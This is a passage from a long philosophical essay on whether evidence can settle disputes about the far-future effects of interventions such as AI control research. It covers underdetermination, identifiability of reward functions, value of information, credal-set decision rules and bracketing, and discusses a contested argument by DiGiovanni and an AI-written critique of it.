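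DiGiovanni thinks this underestimates how badly the work could backfire. His ranges include distributions on which AI control research makes the future worse, as in the tables of Alice and Bob's values and the examples that followed. To exclude all of these, Greaves and MacAskill would need to put limits on both the value of each long-run state and the harm from side effects. But DiGiovanni has to show that a reasonable person could give the chains of events leading to harm enough weight to outweigh the benefits, not just that such chains are possible.

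One defense of a positive verdict, which DiGiovanni attributes to MacAskill and the AI researcher Nate Soares, is that the effects nobody has thought of cancel out in expectation, as they do for the old lady. DiGiovanni objects that discovering a new danger should change our opinion of the dangers we have not yet discovered, so the unknown effects would no longer cancel out. This objection is not enough on its own, because a person can think the unknown effects balanced today and still revise that estimate, in either direction, after each discovery. DiGiovanni also has to show that any particular size of revision would be arbitrary.

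Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objects that we are also unaware of many possible effects of ordinary decisions, yet nobody concludes that we are clueless about those decisions. DiGiovanni replies that the difference is one of degree. We understand fairly well how everyday actions work and have a long record of getting them right, but we have neither that understanding nor such a record for the far future. In his view, we are clueless once the verdict depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details.

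In the question session, a participant posting on behalf of the AI model Claude asked DiGiovanni whether a distribution belongs in the credal set whenever the evidence does not rule it out, or only when there is some positive reason to take it seriously. DiGiovanni answered that nobody has a complete standard. He recommends setting probabilities in the usual way and including several distributions when the choice between them seems arbitrary. Under this rule, the width of a person's set depends on which choices seem arbitrary to her. Greaves and MacAskill can therefore look at the same evidence as DiGiovanni, find it unreasonable to include a distribution on which AI risk work does harm, and end up with a set in which the work helps on every distribution.

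Neither side has persuaded the other. In August 2026, a competition for the best criticisms of DiGiovanni's argument drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, *Results*, 2026). The philosopher Elliott Thornley won first place. The three judges, including DiGiovanni, withheld a further prize of up to $50,000 because the essays had not significantly changed their minds.

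## What can separate hypotheses that present evidence cannot?

Philosophers of science have argued for more than a century about whether evidence can ever single out one theory. If it never can, disputes in physics have the same problem as disputes about the year 2300. But scientists have managed to choose between many theories that once fit the evidence equally well, and their methods give some idea of which disputes about the long-run future could be settled by evidence.

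### Can evidence single out one theory?

The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that scientists never test a hypothesis alone, because to get a prediction from it they also need assumptions about their instruments and everything else that might affect the result. A failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Uranus, which strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws implied. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the laws and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth must be, and astronomers found Neptune in 1846. Le Verrier later tried to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit in the same way, with a planet called Vulcan, but nobody found it. This time Newton's laws were wrong, and Einstein's general relativity explained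 the orbit without another planet.

W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's point from physics to all knowledge. He held that people can keep any belief, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs. Someone who expects brick houses on Elm Street but sees none can conclude that there are none, that she is on another street, or that she is hallucinating. Bas van Fraassen added a case that no observation could settle, because Newton's mechanics makes the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant velocity.

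In *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, Tulodziecki (2025) identifies two premises in the argument that evidence never favours one theory over all its rivals. The first is that every theory has an incompatible rival that makes the same predictions. The second is that only a theory's agreement with observation counts for or against it.

Duhem's point gives only weak support to the first premise. Worrall (2009) argues in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence* that one can always construct a rival that fits the data collected so far, but that the data need not support it as well as they support the original theory. Suppose that Newton's laws with a hidden planet allowed a hundred equally probable values for Mercury's anomaly, depending on the planet's size and distance, while general relativity allowed only the value astronomers measured. Both theories would fit the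 measurement, but it would favour general relativity by 100 to 1.

Larry Laudan made a related objection to Quine, that being able to keep a belief does not make it reasonable to keep it. Quine could reply that standards of reasonableness are also beliefs that people can revise. But two people who share a standard can still use it to settle a dispute.

We can construct a rival to any theory by supposing that the world obeys the theory when someone is observing it and behaves differently the rest of the time. Tulodziecki notes that such rivals threaten ordinary beliefs about tables as much as scientific beliefs about electrons, so they do not reveal a problem specific to science. John Earman found more serious examples. Newtonian gravity can be treated as a force or as a curvature of spacetime, and general relativity allows universes with different overall shapes that even an immortal observer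 could not tell apart. These examples all come from highly mathematical physics, and it is unclear how common such cases are in other fields.

### New instruments and indirect support

In the best-known reply, published in 1991, Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued that any verdict of equivalence is provisional, because new instruments change what people can observe and new background knowledge changes what a theory predicts. For example, general relativity and Newton's laws with Vulcan both fitted Mercury's orbit. During an eclipse in 1919, Arthur Eddington measured how far the sun's gravity shifted the apparent positions of stars. Newton's theory implied about half the shift that Einstein's did, and the measurements favoured Einstein's.

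Laudan and Leplin's reply shows that some ties between hypotheses break, but not whether or when a particular tie will. Acuña and Dieks (2013), in *Another Look at Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination of Theory Choice*, likewise conclude that Laudan and Leplin did not refute the problem and showed only that science has tools that may eventually solve it.

Laudan and Leplin also attacked the second premise, arguing that a theory's correct predictions may not be evidence for it. Singh (2022), in *Empirical Equivalence & Underdetermination*, discusses their example of a theory that reading scripture brings on puberty. If a thousand boys read it from the age of seven and all reach puberty by 16, the theory has predicted this correctly, but people who don't hold the theory would have predicted the same result.

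Evidence can support a hypothesis that does not predict it. Suppose a geologist gives continental drift a 20% chance. If drift is true, every region's climate must once have been very different. If it is false, she thinks such climate changes are 30% likely, so her overall probability for them is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44%. She then finds that the magnetism of old rocks is out of line with the Earth's present poles, which is ten times as likely if the continents have moved as if they have not. Her probability for drift rises to 71%. If the magnetism is evidence about climate only because it is evidence about drift, her probability for the climate changes rises to 80%.

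Samir Okasha objected that this argument combines incompatible principles of confirmation. If evidence for one part of a theory supports the whole, and support for the whole extends to every part, then anything can support anything. We could join "the moon is made of cheese" to a claim about magnetic rocks, and then use the rocks as evidence that the moon is made of cheese. Bayes's rule avoids this. The rocks raise the probability of the joint claim, but not of the claim about the moon, because nothing connects the two. Continental drift does connect magnetism with climate, so magnetic evidence can support a claim about climate.

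Indirect support can't separate hypotheses that are fully observationally equivalent, because they also assign the same probability to the indirect evidence. It helps when two hypotheses make the same predictions about one kind of data but belong to larger theories that make different predictions about another. Acuña (2013) argues in *On the Empirical Equivalence Between Special Relativity and Lorentz's Ether Theory* that evidence can decide between those two theories even though their predictions are equivalent.

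Many philosophers would choose between the remaining theories by preferring those that are simpler or explain more. Tulodziecki doubts that this works as a general rule, because when scientists seriously disagree, each competing theory usually has some of these virtues.

### Alternatives nobody has thought of

Kyle Stanford gave up the claim that every theory has a rival with identical predictions. He argued from history that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that their evidence already supported. Descartes's mechanics replaced Aristotle's, Newton's replaced Descartes's, and Einstein's replaced Newton's, and each time the older evidence also fitted the new theory. Philip Kitcher had asked critics to produce a rival before expecting anyone to doubt a good theory. Stanford's history suggests that failure to produce one is weak evidence that none exists.

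His argument threatens explanations more than predictions. A new theory usually keeps the old one's successful predictions under conditions scientists have already tested, which is why engineers can still use Newton's laws to steer spacecraft. An unknown rival theory is most likely to predict something different under untested conditions, and people who try to influence the far future have to make predictions about such conditions.

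### A new kind of data

The prankster's equations for supply and demand fitted every recorded price and quantity, but weather records could show that they are false. Suppose the good is wheat, and a wet year adds 18 to the quantity that farmers offer at every price. Under the true equations, the average price falls from 45 to 36 and the average quantity rises from 55 to 64. If rain doesn't affect how much people want to buy, both points lie on the demand curve, so people buy one more unit for each unit the price falls. The prankster's demand equation implies sales of 58 at a price of 36, not 64.

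He could answer that people also want 6 more units of wheat when it rains, and his equation would fit again. The new records therefore help only if we assume that rain doesn't affect demand. But the economist can check this assumption, for example by asking whether bakers use more flour in wet years. To predict the effect of a tax, she also needs the slope of the supply curve, which she could find similarly, from something that shifts only demand.

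### An experiment

Suppose half of all children play violent video games, and 40% of those who play are aggressive, compared with 20% of the rest. A causal graph draws an arrow from each cause to its effect. If nobody has recorded neglect, the three graphs in the table all fit these figures exactly, but they predict different results if someone intervenes.

| Causal graph | Aggressive children if nobody can play | Children who play if a programme ends aggression |
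|---|---|---|
| Games → aggression | 20% | 50% |
| Aggression → games | 30% | 43% |
| Games ← neglect → aggression | 30% | 50% |

Taking the games away would show whether they cause aggression, but it would not distinguish the other two explanations. The second experiment would.

Two graphs of the same variables are Markov equivalent when they imply the same independences, meaning that the same variables are unrelated, either overall or with others held fixed. The chain neglect → games → aggression is Markov equivalent to its reverse, and to a graph in which games cause both neglect and aggression. In all three, neglect and aggression are related overall but unrelated among children who play games and among children who don't.

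We can sometimes tell which way the arrows point without an experiment. Suppose neglect and games are unrelated overall, and each makes aggression more likely. Among aggressive children, those who don't play are then more likely to be neglected, because something else must account for their aggression. None of the other three graphs implies this pattern. To draw this inference, we have to assume that there are no unrecorded common causes and that no effects exactly cancel out.

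### A new setting

Computer scientists face a similar problem when they try to infer what someone wants from what she does. They represent her aims by a reward function, which gives a number to each step she might take, and assume she tries to get a high total, with later rewards counting for less. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions cannot be told apart even with unlimited data.

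One way to change a reward function without changing behaviour is potential shaping. Attach any number Φ(s) to each situation s, let γ be the discount factor, and add

γΦ(next situation) − Φ(present situation)

to the reward for each step. Over a whole sequence of steps, the additions cancel except for −Φ(starting situation), which is the same whatever the person does. Her best choices therefore stay the same.

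Other differences between hypotheses become observable when the environment changes. Suppose a courier can take a valley road, worth 6 to her, or a mountain road that is clear half the time. One hypothesis is that she values the mountain road at 10 when it is clear and 0 when it is blocked. Another is that she values it at 5 in either case. Under both, the mountain road is worth 5 on average, so she takes the valley road. If a new snowplough keeps the mountain road clear 90% of the time, its average value rises to 9 under the first hypothesis and stays at 5 under the second, so she will change her route only if the first is true. We can learn even less from her choices about how she values a bridge that nobody has built, since Skalse and colleagues show that any reward for an impossible step is consistent with the same behaviour.

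The ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result for our purpose, such as predicting the courier's route before the snowplough arrives. It matters when conditions change. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves, for a wide class of assumptions about how people choose, that a reward function learned in one environment may lead to the wrong actions in another, or for someone who discounts the future at a slightly different rate.

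Watching the same person in several environments can remove the ambiguity. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that recent work shows two environments are enough if they differ sufficiently. The usual assumption is that the courier takes the better road more often but not always, so how often she chooses it shows how much better she thinks it is. If we find that the mountain road is worth 5 to her when it is clear half the time and 9 when it is clear 90% of the time, the only values that fit both are 10 when the road is clear and 0 when it isn't.

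The environments must differ substantially, because small differences magnify errors. If the snowplough raised the chance of a clear road only to 51%, an error of 0.1 in the estimated change in value would shift the inferred gap between a clear road and a blocked one by 10. At 90%, the same error would shift the gap by only 0.25. Finite data cannot make the inferred rewards exactly right, so *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) looks for rewards that are nearly right across a range of environments. The 2026 paper works out which environments to observe first, because demonstrations are expensive.

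All of this assumes that the courier wants the same things in both settings. People who infer an AI system's aims from its behaviour in tests need the same assumption, and they need tests in which good and bad aims would lead to different behaviour.

### A tested theory

In 1705 Edmond Halley proposed that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were a single comet, and predicted its return in 1758. Until then, the sky would have looked much the same if they had been three comets that each passed once. The comet reappeared on Christmas Day 1758, but people already had good reason to believe Halley, because the three recorded paths were so similar and he had used Newton's laws, which had passed many tests on the planets. A theory tested on early events can therefore support one hypothesis over another long before their predictions differ.

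Le Verrier's search for the planet Vulcan shows the risk of relying on laws outside the conditions where they have succeeded. He used the same laws, Newton's, that had led him to Neptune, but they were slightly wrong about Mercury, which orbits closer to the sun, where gravity is stronger. The error was only about 43 arcseconds per century, roughly a hundredth of a degree, and the laws' success with the outer planets did not reveal it.

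### Bounds

When no new data, experiment, new setting or tested theory is available, an investigator can still report the identified set, which is all the values that fit the existing data. The economist Charles Manski has developed this approach since the late 1980s. Suppose half of a group of unemployed people choose to take a training course, and 60% of them find work, compared with 40% of the others. How much higher or lower would the share in work be if everyone took the course than if no one did?

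If everyone took the course, the half who already took it would still have a 60% employment rate, and the other half could have any rate from 0 to 100%, so the total would be between 30% and 80%. If no one took it, the same reasoning gives a total between 20% and 70%. The effect of the course is therefore between 30 − 70 = −40 and 80 − 20 = +60 percentage points, and assumptions narrow this range.

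| Assumption | Effect on the share in work, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −40 to +60 |
| The course never costs anyone a job | 0 to +60 |
| Those who chose the course would do at least as well as the others, with or without it | −40 to +20 |
| Both of these | 0 to +20 |
| The two groups would do equally well under the same conditions | +20 |

Without assumptions, the range for a yes-or-no outcome like this is always 100 points wide and includes zero. The data halve the initial range of −100 to +100 but can't show whether the course helps. The table lets two people see which assumption they disagree about and how much it affects the range. Such a table is less useful for the value of the far future, which has no agreed upper or lower limit. The range without assumptions is then infinite, as it is for some surrogate outcomes.

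### What researchers learn from an assumption

Researchers usually go beyond bounds by making an identifying assumption, one under which they could answer their question with enough data. Ellis and Spiegler (2024), in *Identifying Assumptions and Research Dynamics*, model a research community that does this repeatedly. Before each study, the community judges whether the assumption is plausible enough under that study's conditions. If so, it updates its beliefs as if the assumption were exactly true; otherwise, it ignores the study.

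In their first example, researchers want to know how altruistic people are, but people behave better when someone is watching. A typical result is

s = ω₁ + θω₂ + noise,

where ω₁ is true altruism, ω₂ is the effect of being fully watched, and θ is how far the study's design fails to remove that effect. The researchers assume that θ is zero. Suppose people would give a stranger $2 unobserved and $3 if fully watched. If the accepted studies have values of θ spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, the average gift in them is $2.20. The researchers become more and more certain that true altruism is worth $2.20, and more studies of this quality never correct them.

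As researchers grow more confident, they become stricter about which studies they accept. When they were unsure about altruism, a small effect of being watched hardly mattered next to their other uncertainty, but now it matters more. They therefore reject studies they would once have accepted, but they still accept some imperfect ones, so some bias remains. Ellis and Spiegler prove that no community in their model can keep lowering its standards forever. In a second example, where a hidden factor affects both the supposed cause and its effect, standards stay constant and the bias remains. Ellis and Spiegler also find cases in which the community could settle on any of several beliefs, depending on which results happened to come first.

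The community could avoid the bias by comparing studies. If a study with θ = 0.1 finds an average gift of $2.10 and another with θ = 0.4 finds $2.40, then being fully watched adds $1 and true altruism accounts for $2. Ellis and Spiegler leave such comparisons out of their model because, in the economics research they know, people judge each study's assumptions separately. Other fields sometimes compare well-designed studies with poorly designed ones, so the model probably overstates the bias in those fields.

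There is a good reason to make identifying assumptions: without them, people's long-run beliefs would still depend on their priors, and research could not produce a consensus. But the example also shows that a community can confidently agree on the wrong number. If most people who work on AI risk assumed that the effects they had not thought of cancel out, they could agree on whether an intervention does more good than harm without any evidence for that assumption.

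### Could anyone test a theory of long-run effects?

In the July 2026 question session that Tremlett and DiGiovanni hosted, Ben West asked DiGiovanni what prevents people from knowing whether something like founding an AI safety movement makes the far future better. West suggested three possible obstacles. Perhaps nobody has yet built the right theory. Perhaps nobody could ever check such a theory, because we never observe how good the far future turns out to be, and success with near-term predictions doesn't carry over to far-future ones. Or perhaps no theory would contain the most important considerations.

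DiGiovanni answered that it was mostly the first, though he was open to the others. He thought that enough information about the world, combined with good reasoning, could in principle overcome the problem without anyone observing the far future. Halley's comet supports this, since Halley's readers did not need to wait until 1758 to take his prediction seriously. But they had a theory that worked for every known planet and records of the comet going back 150 years, while the history of movements that tried to shape a powerful new technology contains far fewer cases.

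West asked whether a theory of such movements as good as 20th-century economics would be enough. DiGiovanni suspected it would not, though he found it hard to say without knowing what the theory would look like. The theory would have to cover an enormous web of causes and still be simple enough to use, since an equation that described everything would not help if nobody could solve it.

His doubts about near-term forecasting records are partly about precision. A forecaster whose probabilities are typically off by two percentage points could still tell whether AI control research raises or lowers the chance of a takeover by half a point, if her error is the same with and without the research. If she overestimates both chances by two points, for example, the error cancels when she compares them. A better test is whether she can predict the difference that interventions make. Forecasting tournaments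 rarely measure that difference, because only one of the two outcomes ever happens, but randomised trials measure it for interventions such as job training. Similar tests could check the early steps of a theory of AI safety movements, such as whether training in safety research makes people more likely to join companies that build advanced AI.

Such tests would not entirely remove West's second obstacle. People would still have to assume that the theory holds under unfamiliar conditions. Alice and Bob also could not use a theory of cause and effect to decide how much a galaxy of simple, contented lives is worth.

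The third obstacle covers two kinds of consideration. Some, like Stanford's alternatives, are ones nobody has thought of yet but someone still may. Others may be permanently unknowable. DiGiovanni mentions facts about worlds with no causal connection to ours, and about whoever might be running our world as a simulation. If such facts affect whether an intervention is good or bad overall, none of the methods that worked for wheat, video games or comets would reveal them, and people would have to rely on their priors, as they do with Descartes's demon.

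DiGiovanni guessed that people are getting slightly better at predicting long-run outcomes, because the rapid progress of AI puts them in a better position to reason about what will govern the far future. He also thought that sufficiently advanced AI might overcome the difficulty of making such predictions. If an AI system produced a theory of long-run effects, people would have to decide whether to trust it before they could check its main predictions. Their best evidence would be how well the theory predicted the effects of interventions over shorter periods.

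## Is it worth gathering more evidence, and how can one act without it?

Evidence takes time and money to gather, and some of it wouldn't change what anyone does. Before paying for an experiment or waiting for a result, a person can estimate how much better her decision is likely to turn out if she sees the evidence first. Decision theorists call this expected improvement the value of information.

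### What a signal is worth

Suppose Alice can fund an intervention that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Funding it has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and doing nothing is worth 0, so without more evidence she should fund it.

Suppose she can first see a signal that is right 80% of the time. It will be favourable with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. A favourable signal raises the chance that the intervention is good to about 86%, which makes acting worth 7.1. An unfavourable signal lowers the chance to 27%. Acting would then be worth −4.5, so she does nothing. Her expected result is 0.56 × 7.1 + 0.44 × 0 = 4, so the signal is worth 2.

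| How often the signal is right | Likelihood ratio | Expected result with the signal | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 80% | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 95% | 19 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 100% | unlimited | 6 | 4 |

A signal with a likelihood ratio of 1 adds nothing. The 60% signal carries information but is also worth nothing to Alice, because an unfavourable result would only bring her odds to even, where acting is no worse than not acting. Similarly, a question could score well as a crux in the 2023 forecasting experiment and still be useless to a donor who would make the same grant either way.

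People who disagree about whether an intervention does good or harm can still agree that evidence is worth having. Bob gives this one only a 30% chance of being good, so he would not fund it. Seeing the 80% signal first would raise his expected result from 0 to 1, so the signal is worth 1 to him, as it is to Alice.

A signal's value depends on when it arrives as well as how accurate it is. If waiting for the 80% signal shrinks both the possible gain and the possible loss, Alice should wait only if they shrink by less than half, because shrinking them by half would reduce her expected gain from 4 to the 2 she could expect by acting now. If two hypotheses are equivalent up to a date, waiting for only part of that time reduces the value of acting without helping to tell them apart.

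### Can free evidence make a decision worse?

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone who has a single prior, updates by Bayes's rule and maximises expected value. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the argument to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

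Write Aⱼ for the available actions, Eₖ for the possible results of an experiment, and EU for expected value. Good's theorem is that

Σₖ P(Eₖ) × maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ P(Eₖ) × EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ).

On the left, the person picks the best action after seeing the result, while on the right she has to pick one action for all results. She could always ignore the result and take that same action, so the left side cannot be smaller. In Alice's case the left side is 4 and the right side is 2. A misleading signal may still lead her to reject a good intervention, but seeing the result cannot make her worse off on average.

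Pruss (2026) points out that evidence is "free" only if performing the experiment doesn't itself change what the options are worth. Starting a car, for instance, uses petrol, which can change the value of a bet that depends on how much is left. Evidence about AI interventions often fails this condition. For example, a company that pauses development to find out how its rivals respond changes its competitive position by pausing.

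The theorem can also fail when a person's beliefs are too vague to be represented by a single prior. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, give an example in which ten black and ten white marbles are split between two urns, ten to each. Nobody knows how the colours are divided. A fair coin selects an urn, and Alice may bet on drawing a black marble from it, winning 3 if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong. Each of the twenty marbles is equally likely to be drawn, so the chance of black is one half and the bet has an expected value of 1.

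If Alice first learns which urn the coin selected, her probability for black spreads from 50% to the whole range from 0 to 100%, because that urn might contain anything from no black marbles to ten. Philosophers call this dilation. The bet is now worth anything from −1 to +3. If she follows gamma-maximin, a cautious rule that selects the option with the best worst case, she will refuse the bet and end up with 0. Since she can foresee this, she would pay any amount below 1 to avoid finding out which urn it is.

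Stewart and Nielsen (2022), in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, show that dilation is not the opposite of the merging of opinions, although some philosophers have described it that way. In the earlier example, a fair coin toss drove Alice and Bob apart over a statement they had both thought 50% likely. A credal set containing both their opinions would dilate, yet the total variation distance between the two is 0.8 before and after the toss, because they already disagreed by that much about the claim G. In another example from Stewart and Nielsen, two distributions start 0.10 apart and end up farther apart whatever the result of the experiment.

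### Choosing with a credal set

Many philosophers who use credal sets prefer maximality, a more permissive rule than gamma-maximin. Under this rule, one option is better than another if its expected value is at least as high on every distribution in the set and higher on at least one. A person may choose any option that has no better alternative.

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two charities. One grants a wish to a sick child, which is worth 1, and the other saves a child from malaria, which is worth 10. The future is worth +50, or −100 if humanity runs out of resources. The chance of running out is 30% if the donor funds the wish, but anywhere from 30% to 80% if she saves the child, because of possible effects on population. The wish then has an expected value of 6, while saving the child has one between −60 and +15.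 Neither option is better across that whole range, so maximality permits both.

A donor who acts on a single best guess gets a definite answer from the same figures. She should save the child if she puts the chance at 35% and pay for the wish if she puts it at 37%. Her evidence can hardly support one of these numbers over the other, which is the main reason for using a credal set.

Maximality also treats free evidence better than gamma-maximin does. Bradley and Steele prove that it sometimes permits a person to pay to avoid evidence but never requires them to. If Alice learns which urn the coin selected, maximality lets her bet or refuse in either case. On the distribution where the first urn holds all the black marbles, learning is worth −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5, depending on what she then does. Paying a small fee to stay ignorant is worth just under 1, so it isn't clearly better. By Good's theorem,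 for every distribution in the set, some pattern of later choices makes learning at least as good as staying ignorant, and maximality always permits those choices. Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible rule for credal sets can do better.

Evidence can even settle a choice that a credal set leaves undecided. In the earlier example of an intervention worth +10 or −10, Alice might be able to say only that it has between a 30% and a 70% chance of being good.

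| Policy | Expected value at 30% | Expected value at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 0 |
| Act now | −4 | +4 |
| See the 80% signal, and act only if it is favourable | +1 | +5 |
| Flip a coin, and act only if it lands heads | −2 | +2 |

She can't rank acting now against never acting, but looking first beats both at every probability in her range. This depends on her knowing how reliable the signal is. If the signal might be right anywhere from 50% to 80% of the time, looking first could be as bad as relying on a coin flip, and she can no longer rank it above never acting.

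### Simulating agents who don't know what is best

*The Learning Trap* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to DiGiovanni's argument that we have no impartial reason to prefer any action to any other. Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's AI models, wrote the essay and its simulations. Dan Pandori, a software engineer, chose the line of criticism, reproduced the results and submitted the essay to a competition for criticisms of DiGiovanni's argument.

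The first simulation has ten interventions of unknown value, about half of them harmful, and a safe option worth 0. An agent chooses one option at each of 500 steps and receives noisy feedback whenever it tries an intervention. One agent is an ordinary Bayesian with a single prior. Two others start with the same credal set, in which the average value of each intervention can be anything from −1.5 to +1.5. The "defaulter" chooses the safe option unless some intervention beats it on every distribution in the set. The "free-picker" chooses at random among the options that maximality permits.

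Over 300 runs, the Bayesian earned 661 on average and the free-picker 670, a difference that could be due to chance. An agent that always knew the best intervention would have earned about 770. The defaulter earned nothing because it never acted. The free-picker's random choices produced feedback, which cut its permissible options from eleven to fewer than two by step 100.

The defaulter's result was predictable without a simulation, because its range for every intervention initially includes both positive and negative values, and only acting could narrow that range. The free-picker's success is more informative, because it shows that a person can do well without settling on a best guess. But the feedback in this model measures an intervention's whole value, and nobody gets such feedback about the far future.

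In the second simulation, the agent gets no feedback. It chooses once between two actions, one of which does exactly as much good as the other does harm. Over 200,000 trials, acting on a best guess averaged 0.001, the same as flipping a coin and indistinguishable from zero. The essay concedes that DiGiovanni is right about such cases.

That concession may go too far. The model draws the agent's best guess independently of the truth, so the guess could not have done better than the coin. A guess that was right 51% of the time would have done slightly better. DiGiovanni and his critics disagree about whether people's best guesses about the far future are even that good, and the model assumes they are not.

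### When is it worth exploring?

In the third model, an agent can stay in a familiar domain, which yields 1 per step, or enter an unfamiliar one. With probability p, the unfamiliar domain turns out to be favourable and yields 2 per step from then on. Otherwise the agent suffers a single loss of 50, misses one step's income and goes home. Over T steps, exploring gains about T if it goes well and costs 51 if it goes badly, so it is worthwhile if p is above roughly 51/(51 + T). The essay gives these thresholds:

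| Number of steps | Lowest p at which exploring is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 0.17 |
| 500 | 0.09 |

Suppose an agent can say only that p is between 0.15 and 0.9. With 500 steps ahead, exploring is better at every value of p in that range, so maximality requires exploring. An agent who cannot compare two acts may still be able to compare two policies, as Alice could with the 80% signal.

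The essay argues that real altruists are in this position because people discover new considerations by acting. People learned of the dangers that DiGiovanni now cites by trying things and running into problems, not by reasoning alone.

DiGiovanni made three replies. First, he denied ever recommending inaction. If two options are incomparable, that gives no more reason to do nothing than to act, and a person may have other kinds of reasons for choosing one. He is right, and Pandori conceded the point. The defaulter is still a warning to people who treat inaction as the safe choice when they feel clueless.

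His next objection, the most damaging to the exploration model, is that becoming aware of *new* considerations is much easier than becoming aware of *all* the considerations that determine whether an action does more good than harm. In the model, one visit reveals everything about the unfamiliar domain. Suppose instead that a visit reveals the yield of 2 per step, but a favourable domain also has a long-run effect, worth between −3 and +3 per step, that nobody ever observes. Staying there could then be anything from 2 worse to 4 better per step than going home. A longer horizon increases both the possible loss and the possible gain, so it no longer determines which choice is better.

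DiGiovanni also objected that we don't know how many steps we have. With p as low as 0.15, exploring is better only if the expected horizon is at least 289 steps, so the two policies are incomparable if the credal set includes a distribution with an expected horizon of 100. This objection is weaker than the one about hidden effects, because it depends on how short a horizon a reasonable person could expect. It has some force for AI, since people who think that powerful systems may soon permanently set the course of the future can't count on a long period of trial and error. DiGiovanni points out that an endless future could contain unlimited losses as well as gains, so we can't answer the objection by assuming that the gains would outweigh everything else.

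In his reply, Pandori attributed the disagreement to the empirical question of how much people can learn about long-run effects by acting. He said that bad short-term and medium-term forecasts would make him take DiGiovanni's argument more seriously, and asked why good ones had not moved DiGiovanni the other way. He also asked what could happen tomorrow that would persuade DiGiovanni that we can know the long-term consequences of our actions. This is a fair question, because a poor forecasting record can be evidence for cluelessness only if a good one would be evidence against it. DiGiovanni can avoid this conclusion only by treating near-term records as almost irrelevant in both directions, and then it is hard to see what evidence people could collect soon that would bear on the dispute.

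### Does it help to save money and keep options open?

A person who can't tell which action is best might leave the decision to people who will know more. She could save her money, do research, or try to prevent events that would permanently close off choices, such as human extinction. Economists call the benefit of postponing an irreversible choice option value. It is a form of the value of information, so it depends on someone learning something useful before the choice has to be made. For example, a donor to the trust with the sealed deed gains by waiting only if she can wait until the trustees open the deed.

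Option value also depends on who makes the later choice. Suppose Alice saves her money until everyone knows whether her intervention is good. If her successors then do what she would have wanted, the expected result is 0.6 × 10 = 6. If they do the reverse and fund it only when it is harmful, the result is 0.4 × (−10) = −4. With a probability q that they do what she would have wanted, saving is worth

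6q − 4(1 − q) = 10q − 4.

Saving is better than doing nothing if q is above 40%, and better than acting now if q is above 60%. If Alice can say only that q is between 30% and 90%, she can't use maximality to decide whether to save.

For money that Alice keeps for herself over the next few years, q may be close to 1. For the survival of humanity, q depends on what our descendants will do with the future. Alice and Bob disagreed on this point when they considered AI control research. Alice will therefore want to preserve our descendants' options, while Bob has much less reason to.

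DiGiovanni argues that even modest forms of waiting can backfire. Other donors might copy someone who saves, leaving urgent work unfunded. Research might draw a person's attention to a strategy that turns out worse than what she would otherwise have done. A movement that gathers influence for later use may spread dangerous ideas in the process.

These dangers look small for one person's savings. But the expected benefit for the far future is also small and depends on the same uncertain chain of later decisions, so one can't assume that it is larger. When the saver will make the later choice herself and expects decisive evidence before then, it is probably less disputed that keeping options open does more good than harm than it is for most interventions. Neither condition holds for hypotheses that evidence can't distinguish for several centuries.

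### Best guesses, bracketing and other reasons

When no useful evidence will arrive in time, one can still use a single best-guess probability distribution and maximise expected value. This always ranks the options, and Good's theorem applies again. It also avoids an odd result that the philosopher Adam Elga used to argue for precise probabilities. Suppose Alice's probability for rain tomorrow is anywhere from 10% to 90%. Someone offers her a bet that wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't, and then a second bet with the outcomes reversed. Taking both guarantees her $5, but maximality permits her to refuse each in turn.

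The objection that a best guess can be arbitrary, as with the donor's 35% and 37%, also applies to the ends of a credal set. If the upper limit on the chance of running out of resources were 35% instead of 80%, saving the child would be better on every distribution, and the example gives no basis for the 80%. Using a credal set requires two hard judgements instead of one, though small changes in them alter the verdict less often.

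Kollin and colleagues, including DiGiovanni, propose "bracketing", which means setting aside the effects that one can't assess. In the choice between charities, the donor can't tell which donation is better for future people, but she can easily compare saving one child with granting a wish to another. So she sets aside the effects on future people and pays for the malaria nets.

The simplest way to decide what to leave out is to drop each person for whom the comparison is unclear, but this rule can recommend an option that is certain to be worse. Suppose option A gives Ann 1, and gives 10 to either Ben or Cal, depending on an event whose probability nobody can estimate. Option B gives Ann nothing, and gives 20 to whichever of Ben and Cal would have got nothing under A. B produces 20 in total whatever happens, and A produces only 11. But the comparison is unclear for Ben alone and for Cal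 alone, so the simple rule leaves only Ann, who does better under A. Kollin and colleagues therefore look for the largest groups of people for whom the total comparison is clear. In this example that group is all three people, and B is better for them in total.

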